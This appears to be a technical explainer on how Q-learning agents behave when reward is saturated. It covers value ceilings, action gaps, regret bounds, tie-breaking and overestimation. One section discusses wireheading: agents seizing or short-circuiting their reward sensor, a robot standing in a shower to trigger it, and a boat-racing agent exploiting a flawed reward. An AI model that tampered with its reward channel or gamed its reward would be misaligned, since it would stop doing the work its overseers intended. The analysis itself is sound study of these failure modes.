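# What a value-based reinforcement learner does when every action appears to earn maximum reward

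## Q-values, the reward ceiling and the action gap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from a numerical reward. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that collects a lot of reward over time. A value-based agent does this indirectly, by estimating how much future reward each available action will bring and taking the action with the highest estimate. This works because some actions bring more reward than others. If the reward is at its maximum whatever the agent does, all actions are equally good, but the agent still chooses between them by comparing its estimates.

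### Learning the value of an action

Agents of this kind rarely aim at the next reward alone. They maximise the return, a sum of all future rewards in which a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes each later reward count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as the same reward now.

The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. Q*(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes a and then follows the best possible policy. Q* obeys a recursion, with s′ standing for the next state:

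Q*(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

An agent that knew Q* exactly would need nothing else, since the best action in any state is the one with the highest Q*.

In practice the agent has to estimate it. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, starts from arbitrary estimates and adjusts one of them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

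The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). Only r in that target comes from the environment. The rest is the agent's current estimate of the reward that will follow. Learning from estimates of later values in this way is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn at every step without waiting for the final outcome, but it also passes errors along, because a wrong value for s′ becomes part of the target for s. If the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, continues to try all of them, and shrinks α at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to Q*.

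The greedy action is the one with the highest estimated Q-value. An agent that always takes it may never find out that another action is better, so many learners use ε-greedy choice, picking an action uniformly at random with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action 92.5% of the time. The programmer sets ε, and the resulting randomness would occur under any rewards, so it is not evidence about the effect of a saturated reward.

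A table is impractical when the states are game screens or camera images, so a neural network replaces it. The standard design is the deep Q-network. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a network that takes in a state and outputs one value for every action. The agent stores past steps in a replay buffer, draws random samples from it, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between output and target. A slightly older copy of the network supplies the estimates used in the target, which keeps the target fixed for a while.

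All states and actions now share the same parameters instead of having separate entries, so an update meant for one state-action pair also changes the estimates for others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, divide the typical network into an encoder shared by all actions and a separate output head for each action. According to them, an update mainly affects the same action in similar states. Raising the value of "left" in one state also raises it in similar states, while the heads for other actions stay the same. The values of those other actions can still change, because their heads use the same encoder, which changes with every update.

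### The value ceiling

If no single reward can exceed r_max, no return can exceed what the agent would get by collecting r_max at every step for ever. Let V be that sum, r_max + γr_max + γ²r_max + … Everything after its first term equals γV, so V = r_max + γV, and therefore

V = r_max / (1 − γ)

For r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this value ceiling is 1/0.01 = 100. It would be 10 with γ = 0.9 and 1,000 with γ = 0.999, so it depends on the designer's choice of discount as much as on the reward. The return reaches the ceiling only if every reward is the maximum. A single reward of 0 on the next step lowers it to 99.

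Chen and colleagues show that when the reward is a constant r and the same action always has the highest estimated value, repeated updates converge to r/(1 − γ). Learned values approach this limit slowly. For a single action that leads back to its own state, with r = 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update closes one thousandth of the remaining distance to 100. An estimate that starts at 0 needs about 700 updates to reach 50 and about 4,600 to reach 99. Nagarajan and colleagues criticize ordinary Q-learning for this slowness, because estimates start near zero, true values may be far away, and the updates are small.

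The ceiling of 100 holds only for true values, and an ordinary network's estimates can exceed it. The figure also applies only if the task never ends. If every episode stops after 100 steps, the maximum discounted return is about 63.

### The action gap

The greedy choice in a state depends only on the differences between Q-values, so adding 1,000 to all of them would leave it unchanged. The most important difference is the action gap, which is the highest Q-value minus the second-highest. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) defines the gap for problems with two actions as the absolute difference between their exact values, and proves a bound on how much performance an agent loses by acting on inexact values.

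The agent does not have access to the exact Q-values, so the learned gap, computed from its estimates, can differ from the true gap, which is computed from the exact values and is a property of the task. Chen and colleagues write each estimate as the true value plus an error that differs between actions. With two actions, the difference between the estimates is the true difference plus the difference between the errors. When the true difference is zero, any difference between the estimates comes entirely from the errors.

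Suppose two actions in a state are both worth 100, and the agent estimates their values as 99.7 and 100.2. The true gap is 0, but the learned gap is 0.5, so a greedy agent will take the second action every time it visits that state until an update reverses the order. To an observer, its behavior looks as consistent as it would if the second action were actually better.

The true action gap can also be small when immediate rewards differ greatly. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, give the example of an agent with an endless supply of cake. Eating gives a reward of 1 but half the time leads to a bad state that the agent can never leave. Abstaining gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. They set the bad state's value so that eating is slightly worse overall than abstaining. If abstaining has a value of 0 and eating −0.01, for example, the true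 gap is 0.01, and an estimation error slightly larger than that is enough to make the agent eat the cake every time.

### Wireheading

One way an agent can get permanently maximal reward is wireheading, which Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe as short-cutting the reward sensor. The agent takes over its reward channel and gives itself maximum reward. The term goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and ignored food (Africa and Ting, 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*). Wireheading differs from other ways of gaming a reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, mention a boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets while it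 lost every race. That agent exploited a flaw in what the game rewarded, and nobody had tampered with its reward channel. Tampering also does not always keep the reward at its maximum. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, built an agent whose reward is the relief of three artificial needs and gave it an action that resets all three. The first use earns a high reward, but a second use straight afterwards earns nothing because there is no need left to relieve.

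Suppose the takeover works and the reward reads 1 from then on. The agent might stop, act at random, repeat whatever habit it had at the time, or keep acting with a purpose, such as protecting the reward channel. To predict which, we first need to know whether the reward still depends on what the agent does.

### Unconditional and conditional saturation

Suppose a fault leaves the memory register that holds the current reward stuck at 1. The agent reads 1 after every action in every state, and nothing it does can change that. Its return is 100 under any policy, so Q*(s, a) = 100 for every action in every state, and all true action gaps are zero. This is unconditional saturation. The tie comes from the reward being constant and has little to do with how high it is. If the register were stuck at 0.3, every action would be worth 30.

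Suppose a button replaces the register, and the agent receives a reward of 1 on each step it holds the button down and 0 on each step it does not. Holding the button forever is worth 100. Releasing it for one step and then holding it again is worth 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99. The true gap is 1, and this is conditional saturation. An agent that never lets go receives a reward of 1 on every step, like the agent with the stuck register, and its state also has value 100. The two cases differ only in what would follow from actions the agent is not taking, so an observer cannot distinguish them from a log of the agent's rewards.

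*Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, uses the same arithmetic in a proof. With one state and two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0, the Q-values are 1/(1 − γ) and γ/(1 − γ), which differ by exactly 1 for any γ. This gap is the loss from taking the wrong action once and acting optimally afterwards. A policy that always takes the wrong action loses the whole 1/(1 − γ). Africa and Ting prove a more general version for wireheading. If one action always yields a reward of 1 and no honest task action yields more than some r_task below 1, then a single step of honest work lowers the return by at least 1 − r_task. If honest work yields 0.95 and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed gap is only 0.05, while the Q-values are close to 100.

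How much a slip costs also depends on how quickly the agent can restore the condition. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99:

| Situation | Q* of carrying on | Q* of letting go once | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register stuck at 1 (nothing to let go of) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Button, one step without reward | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Button, ten steps without reward | 100 | 90.4 | 9.6 |
| Button that locks for good on release | 100 | 0 | 100 |

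All actions are equally good at the ceiling only when saturation is unconditional. An action has a Q-value of 100 only if it earns a reward of 1 immediately and leads to a state whose value is also 100. If this holds for every action in every state the agent can reach, then every action earns a reward of 1, as with the stuck register.

Real cases can mix the two. In one gridworld from *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement-learning agents, a single tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every observation carries the largest reward the program can handle, about 10¹⁶. The direction of each step matters a great deal until the agent reaches the tile, but if the alteration is permanent, nothing it does afterwards affects its reward. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. Leaving the shower would reduce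 its reward, but waving an arm while standing there would not. So when saturation is conditional, all the actions that preserve the condition can tie exactly for the highest value, while actions that end it have lower values.

Even with the stuck register, saturation is unconditional only if no action the agent can take stops the reward. If one action ends the run, and the rewards with it, that action is worth at most 1 while the others are worth 100.

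An agent does not necessarily stay idle when every action appears to earn maximum reward. Some agents have no idle action, and for those that do, it is only one of the tied options. In the grid puzzles that Metoyer used, the agent has seven actions, and the seventh, "done", normally has no effect. If all seven had exactly equal estimates, a rule that breaks ties at random would choose "done" one time in seven, and a rule that takes the first action on the list would never choose it. Farahmand lets the greedy policy break ties "in an arbitrary deterministic manner", which could favour any action. With the button, doing nothing means letting go, so it is the worst choice available.

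Inaction has a higher true Q-value than acting only if acting is penalized. A penalty of 0.001 per movement gives inaction a true action gap of 0.001, but then the reward is no longer maximal for every action. If the penalty has to pass through the stuck register, it never reaches the agent.

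## Theory: when errors outweigh the gap between actions

An agent whose reward register is stuck at the maximum cannot do badly. Let the reward be r_max after every action in every state, and let π be any policy at all, such as a fixed habit or a coin toss at every step. The rewards are the same whichever actions π selects, so for every state s and action a

Q^π(s, a) = r_max + γr_max + γ²r_max + … = r_max / (1 − γ)

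The right-hand side does not depend on s, a or π, so every policy has the same value and is optimal. Knowing Q* exactly therefore does not help the agent choose an action.

Actions can tie even when the reward varies. If the reward rose and fell with the time of day and no action affected it, some states would be worth more than others, but the actions within each state would still have equal value.

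When saturation is conditional, some actions affect the reward, and the agent has to estimate values accurately enough to tell which. The required accuracy depends on the gap between the actions' values, which can be tiny even if the agent could lose all its later reward.

### Gap sizes when saturation is conditional

Take r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, so that keeping the condition in place is worth 100. Suppose a different action would, with probability p, cost the agent L rewards in a row, starting k steps from now. The true gap is then the discounted sum of the missing rewards times p:

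gap = p · γ^k · (1 − γ^L) / (1 − γ)

The formula gives gaps of 1 and 9.56 for one and ten lost steps that start immediately, as in the button example. For a permanent loss, L is infinite and the formula reduces to 100 · p · γ^k. An extra probability p of permanent loss from the next step onward therefore gives a gap of 99p, which is 0.099 when p is one in a thousand and about 0.0001 when p is one in a million. A certain permanent loss that begins 1,000 steps ahead gives a gap of about 0.0043.

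So the true gap for pausing the reward for ten steps is over 2,000 times the gap for losing it forever 1,000 steps ahead. The ratio is this large because of the discount factor. With γ = 0.999, the gap for the permanent loss would be about 368, out of a maximum value of 1,000.

Q* assumes that the agent behaves optimally after the action in question, so each of these gaps is the reward lost by deviating once. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps in which to repair a failing sensor, and one repair at any point is enough. The true gap between repairing and waiting is zero until the last step, because the agent can still repair the sensor later. On the last step, the gap is 99.

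Small gaps add up when an agent repeats the same mistake. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, use an identity that relates individual decisions to regret, the return an agent loses by following its own policy instead of the best one. Regret equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average shortfall of the chosen actions over the states the agent visits, with earlier visits weighted more heavily. An agent that accepts the one-in-a-thousand risk at every step has a value of about 91, so its regret is about 9, although each choice falls short by only 0.099. With the stuck register, every shortfall is zero, so the regret is also zero.

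### Farahmand's theorem

Farahmand wanted to explain why agents often act almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. In a simulated random walk on a 500-state chain, with γ = 0.95, the largest estimation error shrank like 0.95^k over k rounds of computation, while regret shrank roughly like 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds would reduce the error 13-fold and the regret 115-fold.

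Suppose an agent has two actions in a single state, and its estimate of each action's value is off by at most ε. In the worst case, the estimate for the better action is ε too low and the estimate for the other is ε too high, which shifts the difference between them by 2ε. The greedy action can therefore be wrong only if the true gap is at most 2ε. If the errors are smaller than half the gap, reducing them further does not improve the choice. An agent with errors of up to 0.4 will never release a button when that loses it one step of reward, but it may well accept the one-in-a-thousand risk of permanent loss.

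States differ in their gaps, so a result about the whole problem needs some limit on how common the small ones are. Farahmand assumes that there are constants c > 0 and ζ ≥ 0 such that, for every t > 0,

P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ c · t^ζ

The probability is over the states that an optimal agent visits in the long run. A large ζ means that actions are rarely close in value without being equal. With ζ = 0 and c = 1 the inequality always holds, so it amounts to no assumption at all. For problems with two actions, Farahmand then proves that

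regret ≤ 2^(1+ζ) · c · C · ε^(1+ζ)

Here ε is the largest error in any estimate. The constant C is at least 1/(1 − γ) and accounts for states that the learned policy may visit more often than an optimal agent would. If ζ = 1, halving the errors divides the bound by four.

The proof sorts the states by their true gap:

- If the gap is zero, both actions are worth the same and the choice loses nothing.
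- If the gap is above 2ε, the greedy action is the right one and again nothing is lost.
- If the gap is positive but at most 2ε, the agent may choose wrongly. It then loses at most 2ε, and the assumption limits the probability of such states to c · (2ε)^ζ.

Multiplying the last two quantities bounds the average loss from one decision, and C extends the bound to all later decisions.

The assumption restricts only strictly positive gaps. Farahmand can leave out exact ties because choosing between tied actions loses no reward. A problem with unconditional saturation has no positive gaps, so it satisfies the assumption for every ζ and for arbitrarily small c, and the bound is correctly zero. But the theorem does not determine which of the tied actions the agent takes. Its regret would be zero whichever actions it took, even if its estimates were wrong by 50 in every state.

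Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, call problems in which all actions tie "boring" and trying to control them "futile". They connect this with ζ = 0, which is a little loose, since such problems are consistent with every value of ζ. They also note that a small gap makes the agent more likely to confuse two actions but reduces the value lost when it does. The confusion still matters for predicting the agent's behavior.

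In *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021) extend the result from two actions to any finite number, for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded steps. They replace the gap with a margin, which is the highest Q-value minus the highest Q-value among non-optimal actions. They set the margin to zero when all actions are optimal, a case they say leads to "trivial decision making".

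The margin and the action gap differ when several actions tie for first place. For the house robot in the shower, the action gap is zero, while the margin is the value lost by stepping out, which may be large. With finitely many states there is a smallest positive margin, and a greedy agent whose errors are all below half of it never takes a suboptimal action. Under conditional saturation, a sufficiently accurate agent therefore keeps the condition in place. It may use any of the tied actions to do so, and Hu and colleagues' results hold for every tie-breaking rule.

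Hu and colleagues' main result is that if estimation errors shrink like 1/√n with n recorded steps, regret shrinks like n^(−(1+α)/2), where α plays the same role as ζ. They argue that α = 1 is typical when states are continuous, so regret falls like 1/n. In a simulated problem with two actions, they measured an exponent of −0.96, close to the predicted −1.

### How often the agent chooses wrongly

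The half-gap rule describes the worst case. For a more typical case, suppose the estimates of two actions have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, which would be very accurate for values near 100. The difference between the two errors then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141, and the worse action gets the higher estimate with probability Φ(−gap/0.141), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

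| What the worse action leads to | True gap | Chance that the agent prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| One lost step of reward | 1 | Less than one in a trillion |
| Extra 1-in-1,000 risk of permanent loss | 0.099 | 24% |
| Certain permanent loss, 1,000 steps ahead | 0.0043 | 49% |
| Extra 1-in-1,000,000 risk of permanent loss | 0.0001 | Almost 50% |

These chances apply across many agents, or many states with separate errors. They do not mean that one agent wavers from visit to visit.

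The average reward lost per decision is the gap times the chance of a mistake. It peaks at about 0.024, when the gap is slightly above 0.1. For the permanent loss 1,000 steps ahead, it is only 0.002, even though the agent then chooses between two actions almost at random. Mistakes are more frequent when there are more actions. If only one of seven actions avoids that loss, an agent with these errors picks one of the other six about 85% of the time.

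Real errors are not independent, and any part that all actions share cancels out of the comparison. An agent early in learning might value both actions at about 50 when they are worth about 100, and still rank them correctly. Overestimation also leaves the ranking unchanged if it raises every action equally. In the illustration, a correlation of 0.99 between the two errors would cut the standard deviation of their difference from 0.141 to 0.014. The chance of accepting the one-in-a-thousand risk would drop from 24% to about one in a trillion, but for the permanent loss 1,000 steps ahead, it would drop only from 49% to 38%. Actions in a deep Q-network share an encoder, so some shared error is likely, but how much of the error cancels has to be measured for each agent.

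### Ties produced by rounding

Even perfect estimates of different values can become equal when the computer rounds them for storage. A floating-point number has a fixed number of binary digits, so the spacing between neighboring numbers grows with their size. The following table, also an illustration, compares an action worth exactly 100 with one that carries some danger, assuming that the agent computes both values exactly and then rounds them.

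| Number format | Spacing near 100 | Extra risk of permanent loss that vanishes | Certain permanent loss that vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.0000076 | Below about 1 in 26 million | More than about 1,700 steps ahead |
| float16 | 0.0625 | Below about 1 in 3,200 | More than about 800 steps ahead |
| bfloat16 | 0.5 | Below about 1 in 400 | More than about 600 steps ahead |

When the actions' values round to the same number, the tie-breaking rule determines which action the learner takes, just as it would with a stuck register. A higher ceiling makes this worse. With γ = 0.999, the ceiling is 1,000 and bfloat16 values just below it are 4 apart, so an action that loses a whole step of reward rounds to the same value as one that loses nothing.

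Rounding occasionally widens the gap between actions. In bfloat16, 99.749 becomes 99.5 and 99.751 becomes 100, so a gap of 0.002 grows to 0.5. Rounding is unlikely to matter much in float32, because an estimation error of 0.1 is about 13,000 times the spacing between representable values near 100.

### More frequent decisions, smaller gaps

Gaps also shrink when an agent makes decisions more often. Suppose the button gives a reward of 1 per second, with a discount factor of 0.99 per second. Holding it forever has a value of about 100 however many decisions the agent makes each second. Releasing it for a single decision lowers that value by about 1 if the agent decides once a second, 0.1 at ten decisions a second and 0.01 at a hundred. With the independent errors from before, the chance of a wrong choice rises from negligible to 24% and then to 47%.

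Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm*, write the Q-value as the reward collected during one interval of length Δt plus the discounted value of the state at its end. If rewards are bounded and values change smoothly with the state, one action held for Δt can alter either part only by an amount proportional to Δt. As Δt shrinks, the differences between actions shrink with it, but the Q-values do not. Leemon Baird noticed the problem in the 1990s and proposed learning the difference divided by Δt. Zhu (2026), in *PhiBE-Q-Learning*, instead redefines the Q-value so that the action still affects it as Δt approaches zero.

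Smoothness matters here. If releasing the button for an instant locks it for good, the gap stays near 100 at any frequency.

Deciding more often does not necessarily improve the policy, even with a method that preserves the differences between actions. Yao and colleagues show that shorter intervals between decisions bring the learning problem closer to the continuous-time one but make the estimates noisier for the same number of samples.

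Some agents learn the whole probability distribution of the return instead of its average. For an interval of length h, the difference between two actions' average returns shrinks in proportion to h. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) prove in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the distance between the return distributions can shrink more slowly, in proportion to √h, because random fluctuations over a short interval have a typical size of √h. Cutting the interval to a hundredth would then leave a tenth of the distance between distributions, but only a hundredth of the difference between averages. An agent that ranks actions by average return still depends on the difference between averages. Dividing everything by h stops that difference from shrinking, but makes the random spread grow without limit as h approaches zero.

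Wiltzer and colleagues also trained agents in a simulated options market. At 35 decisions per second, one of the two actions in the starting state ended the episode with a return of 0, the lowest possible. QR-DQN, a standard distributional agent, had difficulty telling the two actions apart, while an agent that learned differences divided by √h identified that action as worse. They attribute this to the shrinking gap, but ending an episode is an abrupt change, which the smoothness argument does not cover, so the true gap need not have been small. The example is better evidence that learned estimates can blur an important difference.

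Learning can still succeed when gaps are small, because errors can shrink along with them. Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026), in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, study tasks of fixed duration T, divided into steps of length δ. The key quantity in their analysis is the error in the slope of the estimated value as the action varies. Under their conditions, this error is of order δ/√k after k episodes, and the loss from each decision is of order δ/k. An episode has T/δ decisions, so δ cancels and the loss per episode is of order T/k. Total regret over K episodes therefore grows only like log K, however often the agent decides. Their conditions allow several optimal actions. However, Blanchet and colleagues prove that, for the general class of problems they consider, the constant in front of log K must grow exponentially with T, so the guarantee weakens quickly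 for longer tasks.

### Continuous actions and exact ties in newer bounds

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor forces, and values vary continuously with them, some actions are arbitrarily close to the best one in value. There is then no second-best action, and the gap disappears even when the best action is unique. Wang and colleagues replace the gap with a growth condition, which requires the Q-value to fall by at least g · d^p at a distance d from the nearest optimal action. They add a condition on how smoothly the estimation error varies between nearby actions, with an exponent q between 0 and 1. When q is above 0, neighboring actions have similar errors and the greedy choice moves less. In a well-behaved case with p = 2 and q = 1, regret can fall like 1/n, compared with 1/√n when q = 0.

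A small example shows why growth matters. Let the true value be 100 − a² for actions a between −1 and 1, and add an error of 0.1a. The greedy action moves from 0 to 0.05, which lowers the true value by 0.0025. If the true value is 100 for every a, the same error moves the greedy action to 1, the edge of the range, and so would an error a thousand times smaller. In this second case the agent loses no reward and the growth condition holds trivially, because every action is optimal and d is always zero.

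*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) treats exact ties more explicitly. Its agents learn only state values and use a predictive model to score actions. If the scores are off by at most Λ, the greedy action can change only in states where the gap is at most 2Λ, which is the half-gap rule again. Λ includes any change in the network since its last stored copy, so a network that is still changing can reorder actions just as an inaccurate one can.

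Unlike Farahmand, Kolomeytsev measures mistakes against the best action according to the agent's current stored values. Those values may differ slightly between actions that truly tie, so a separate term, τ, accounts for the share of states with exact ties under the true values. If every state is tied, τ is 1 and the bound returns to the basic limit of 2Λ, with no improvement from large gaps, even though the actual regret is zero. Kolomeytsev also constructs a problem with positive gaps in which a persistent scoring error η causes a loss of nearly 2γη, however long the agent trains.

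Ties also make it harder to construct a confidence interval for the value of the best policy. Wei (2025), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, shows that standard methods can fail when several policies are optimal and their values respond differently to small changes in the environment. A slight change can then alter which policy is best. Wei's intervals are mainly for the best achievable value, so they do not help predict which tied policy an agent will follow.

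### Small losses of reward and large differences in the world

All of these bounds limit the loss of discounted reward, which can be a poor measure of what the agent's choice changes. Under unconditional saturation, the loss is zero whether the house robot tidies the kitchen or floods it. Under conditional saturation, some consequences count, but only in proportion to their discounted reward. An agent that makes one decision per second and ignores a permanent loss of reward 1,000 steps ahead will stop receiving reward in under 17 minutes, but this lowers its discounted return by only 0.0043 out of a possible 100. A guarantee of 99.99% of the maximum return would therefore cover both an agent that keeps receiving reward for years and one that permanently loses it within the first 20 minutes.

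## Theory: how learning and tie-breaking pick among equal actions

When every action earns the same reward, the reward gives an agent no reason to prefer one, but its learning rule can still produce a strong preference. A small example shows how. An agent has one state and two actions, left and right. Both earn a reward of 1 and lead back to the same state. With γ = 0.9 the value ceiling is 10, so both actions are worth exactly 10. The agent keeps a table with one estimate per action and uses Q-learning with a step size of 0.1:

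Q(a) ← Q(a) + 0.1 · [1 + 0.9 · max(Q(left), Q(right)) − Q(a)]

The environment contains no randomness, so the agent's behavior depends entirely on its starting estimates, its exploration and its tie-breaking rule.

### Starting below the ceiling

Suppose both estimates start at 0 and the tie-breaking rule picks left. The estimate for left rises to 0.1, so a purely greedy agent takes left again. Each update closes 1% of the remaining distance to 10, so the estimate rises to 0.199, then 0.297, and passes 5 after 69 updates and 9.9 after 459. The agent never tries right, so the estimate for right stays at 0. The learned gap between the two actions therefore grows towards 10, although the true gap is 0.

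The same lock-in occurs in larger environments. If all estimates start at 0 and every reward is 1, trying an action raises its estimate above 0 while untried actions stay at 0, so in each state a greedy agent repeats whatever it did there first. If actions always have the same outcome, the agent enters a permanent loop the first time it returns to a state. On an open grid with four directions and random tie-breaking, it has a one in four chance at each new square of stepping straight back, and if it does, it moves back and forth between those two squares forever.

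Random exploration closes the gap between the two estimates. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent takes the non-greedy action on 5% of steps. Once the estimate for left is near 10, the target for right is also near 10, and each try of right moves its estimate a tenth of the way to that target. A gap of 10 falls below 0.01 after 66 tries, or about 1,300 steps. If both estimates start at 0 and left stays ahead, the average gap after t steps is roughly 20 · (0.995^t − 0.9905^t), which peaks at about 4.7 after 142 steps and drops below 0.01 after about 1,500.

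Left usually keeps a tiny advantage as the gap closes, so the agent still takes it 95% of the time when both estimates are almost correct. Exploration can reverse the order only if it comes early. If the agent tries right on its second step, right's target already includes left's estimate of 0.1, so right rises to 0.109 and becomes the greedy action. If the agent first tries right one step later, left is already at 0.199 and right rises only to 0.118.

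### Starting above the ceiling

Now let both estimates start at 12. The agent takes left, whose target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, and the estimate drops to 11.98. Right is now the greedy action, and taking it lowers its estimate to 11.98 too. If the tie-breaking rule always picks left, the agent alternates between left and right. If the rule is random, each pair of steps still contains one left and one right, in random order. Each estimate's excess over the true value of 10 shrinks by 1% per pair, so it takes about 1,050 steps to fall from 2 to 0.01. The gap between the two estimates never exceeds 0.02.

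Unequal starting estimates can delay or prevent the alternation:

| Starting estimates (left, right) | What a purely greedy agent does |
|---|---|
| 12, 12 | Alternates from the start |
| 12, 11 | Takes left 69 times, then alternates |
| 12, 10 | Takes left forever, with its estimate approaching 10 from above |
| 12, 8 | Takes left forever, while the estimate for right stays at 8 |

High starting values are a common way to make a greedy agent explore. *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2001) proves that a greedy agent reaches a near-optimal policy if its starting values are high enough. When saturation is unconditional, every policy is optimal, so this guarantee does not determine which one the agent follows. The paper also proposes a method that gradually raises the values of actions the agent is not taking. In the two-action example, this method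 would make the agent return repeatedly to the neglected action, whatever the starting estimates.

The agent's choices depend on whether its initial value estimates are below or above the maximum reward. Initial estimates of zero are pessimistic if the reward is stuck at 1 and optimistic if it is stuck at −1. In the first case the agent would keep repeating its first action, and in the second it would alternate between actions, although in both cases the two actions earn the same reward.

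### Exact ties

If both estimates start at exactly 10, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so updates change nothing. The tie lasts forever, and the tie-breaking rule determines every choice. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) notes that ties seldom occur in practice unless the algorithm starts in one. Many do, because programmers often fill the table with zeros. The experiments in *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (2023) start this way and break ties by choosing among the top actions with equal probability.

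If all the estimates start at exactly 10, random tie-breaking makes the agent choose at random at every step. If they start at 0, the agent chooses at random only once, then keeps repeating that action because of lock-in.

On a grid where all value estimates are exactly right, an agent that breaks ties randomly wanders, typically ending up about 10 squares from its start after 100 steps. An agent that takes the first action on its list, say "up", walks to the top wall and pushes against it forever. Listing "down" first would send it to the bottom wall instead, though an observer who saw it at either wall might conclude that it had stopped or wanted to be there.

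Some agents choose by softmax, which gives every action a probability that rises with its estimated value. With two actions, the probability of the higher-valued one is 1/(1 + e^(−gap/T)), where the gap is the difference between the two estimates and the temperature T sets how sensitive the choice is to that gap. At T = 1, a gap of 0.01 gives 50.2%. Softmax also prevents lock-in at this temperature. After the first update from 0, the gap is 0.1, so the agent still has a 47.5% chance of trying the other action. At T = 0.001, however, a gap of 0.01 makes the agent take the higher-valued action 99.995% of the time. Softmax therefore gives near-uniform choice only when the learned gaps are small compared with the temperature.

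*Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) compares similar rules for planning problems, where an agent moves to the neighboring state with the lowest estimated cost. Breaking ties at random or choosing probabilistically helps the agent avoid cycling through the same states. Always taking the first of the best options doesn't provide this protection, and the paper tests that rule with and without a separate check that stops the agent from revisiting states.

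A tie-breaking rule can also affect what the agent learns. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies agents that combine several kinds of reward into one utility. In one experiment, two policies were equally good. Agents that broke ties in favor of low-numbered actions mostly learned one of them, and agents that favored high-numbered actions mostly learned the other. Both learned an inferior third policy much less often than agents that broke ties at random. The low-number rule avoided it in 1,493 more trials than random tie-breaking did, almost 30% of the total. Random tie-breaking did worse because the tied actions brought different mixtures of reward. This problem would not arise with a single reward that is always at its maximum, because tied actions would then have the same effect on the estimates.

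### When the updates alternate

In the two-action example, the agent updates only the action it has just taken. Many agents instead learn from stored experience, so they can update an action without choosing it. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, describe a case in which this makes the greedy action switch at every update. In their two-armed bandit, a problem with two actions and no later states, the two estimates start close together, far below two almost identical true values, and the learner updates them in turn. Each update raises one action's estimate above the other's, so that action becomes the greedy one.

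Suppose the estimates are 0 and 0.01, both true values are 10, and the step size is 0.1. Updating the first action raises its estimate to 1, and then updating the second raises its estimate to 1.009. Updating each again gives 1.9 and 1.908. The greedy action switches with every update. With a smaller step size, the estimates need more updates to cover the same distance, so the greedy action switches more often. Schaul and colleagues point out that the total number of switches can be made as large as one likes.

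The left-and-right example behaves the same way if an outside schedule alternates the updates. Starting from 0, the successive estimates are 0.1 for left, 0.109 for right, 0.1998 for left and 0.2161 for right, so the action with the higher estimate changes after every update. The earlier greedy agent started with the same table and rewards but never switched, and the only difference was which actions it updated. The choices in a log can therefore be perfectly consistent or change constantly even when neither action has any advantage.

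### Overestimation among tied actions

When the agent stores its values in a table and the reward is constant, the only errors come from the starting estimates, and updates shrink these errors for every action the agent keeps trying. A neural network keeps adding new errors because its estimates share parameters. Even if these errors average to zero, the maximum in the Q-learning target tends to select estimates that are too high.

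Thrun and Schwartz first analyzed this overestimation in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They assumed that each estimate has an independent error, uniformly distributed between −ε and ε (here ε is the error size, not the exploration rate). For m actions, the resulting bias in the target is at most γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), reached when all the actions are worth the same. If the best action is ahead by more than 2ε, the half-gap rule applies and the bias disappears.

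van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove a lower bound for a state in which all m actions have the same true value V. They assume that the errors of the m estimates sum to zero but are not all zero. If C is the average of the squared errors, then

highest estimate ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1))

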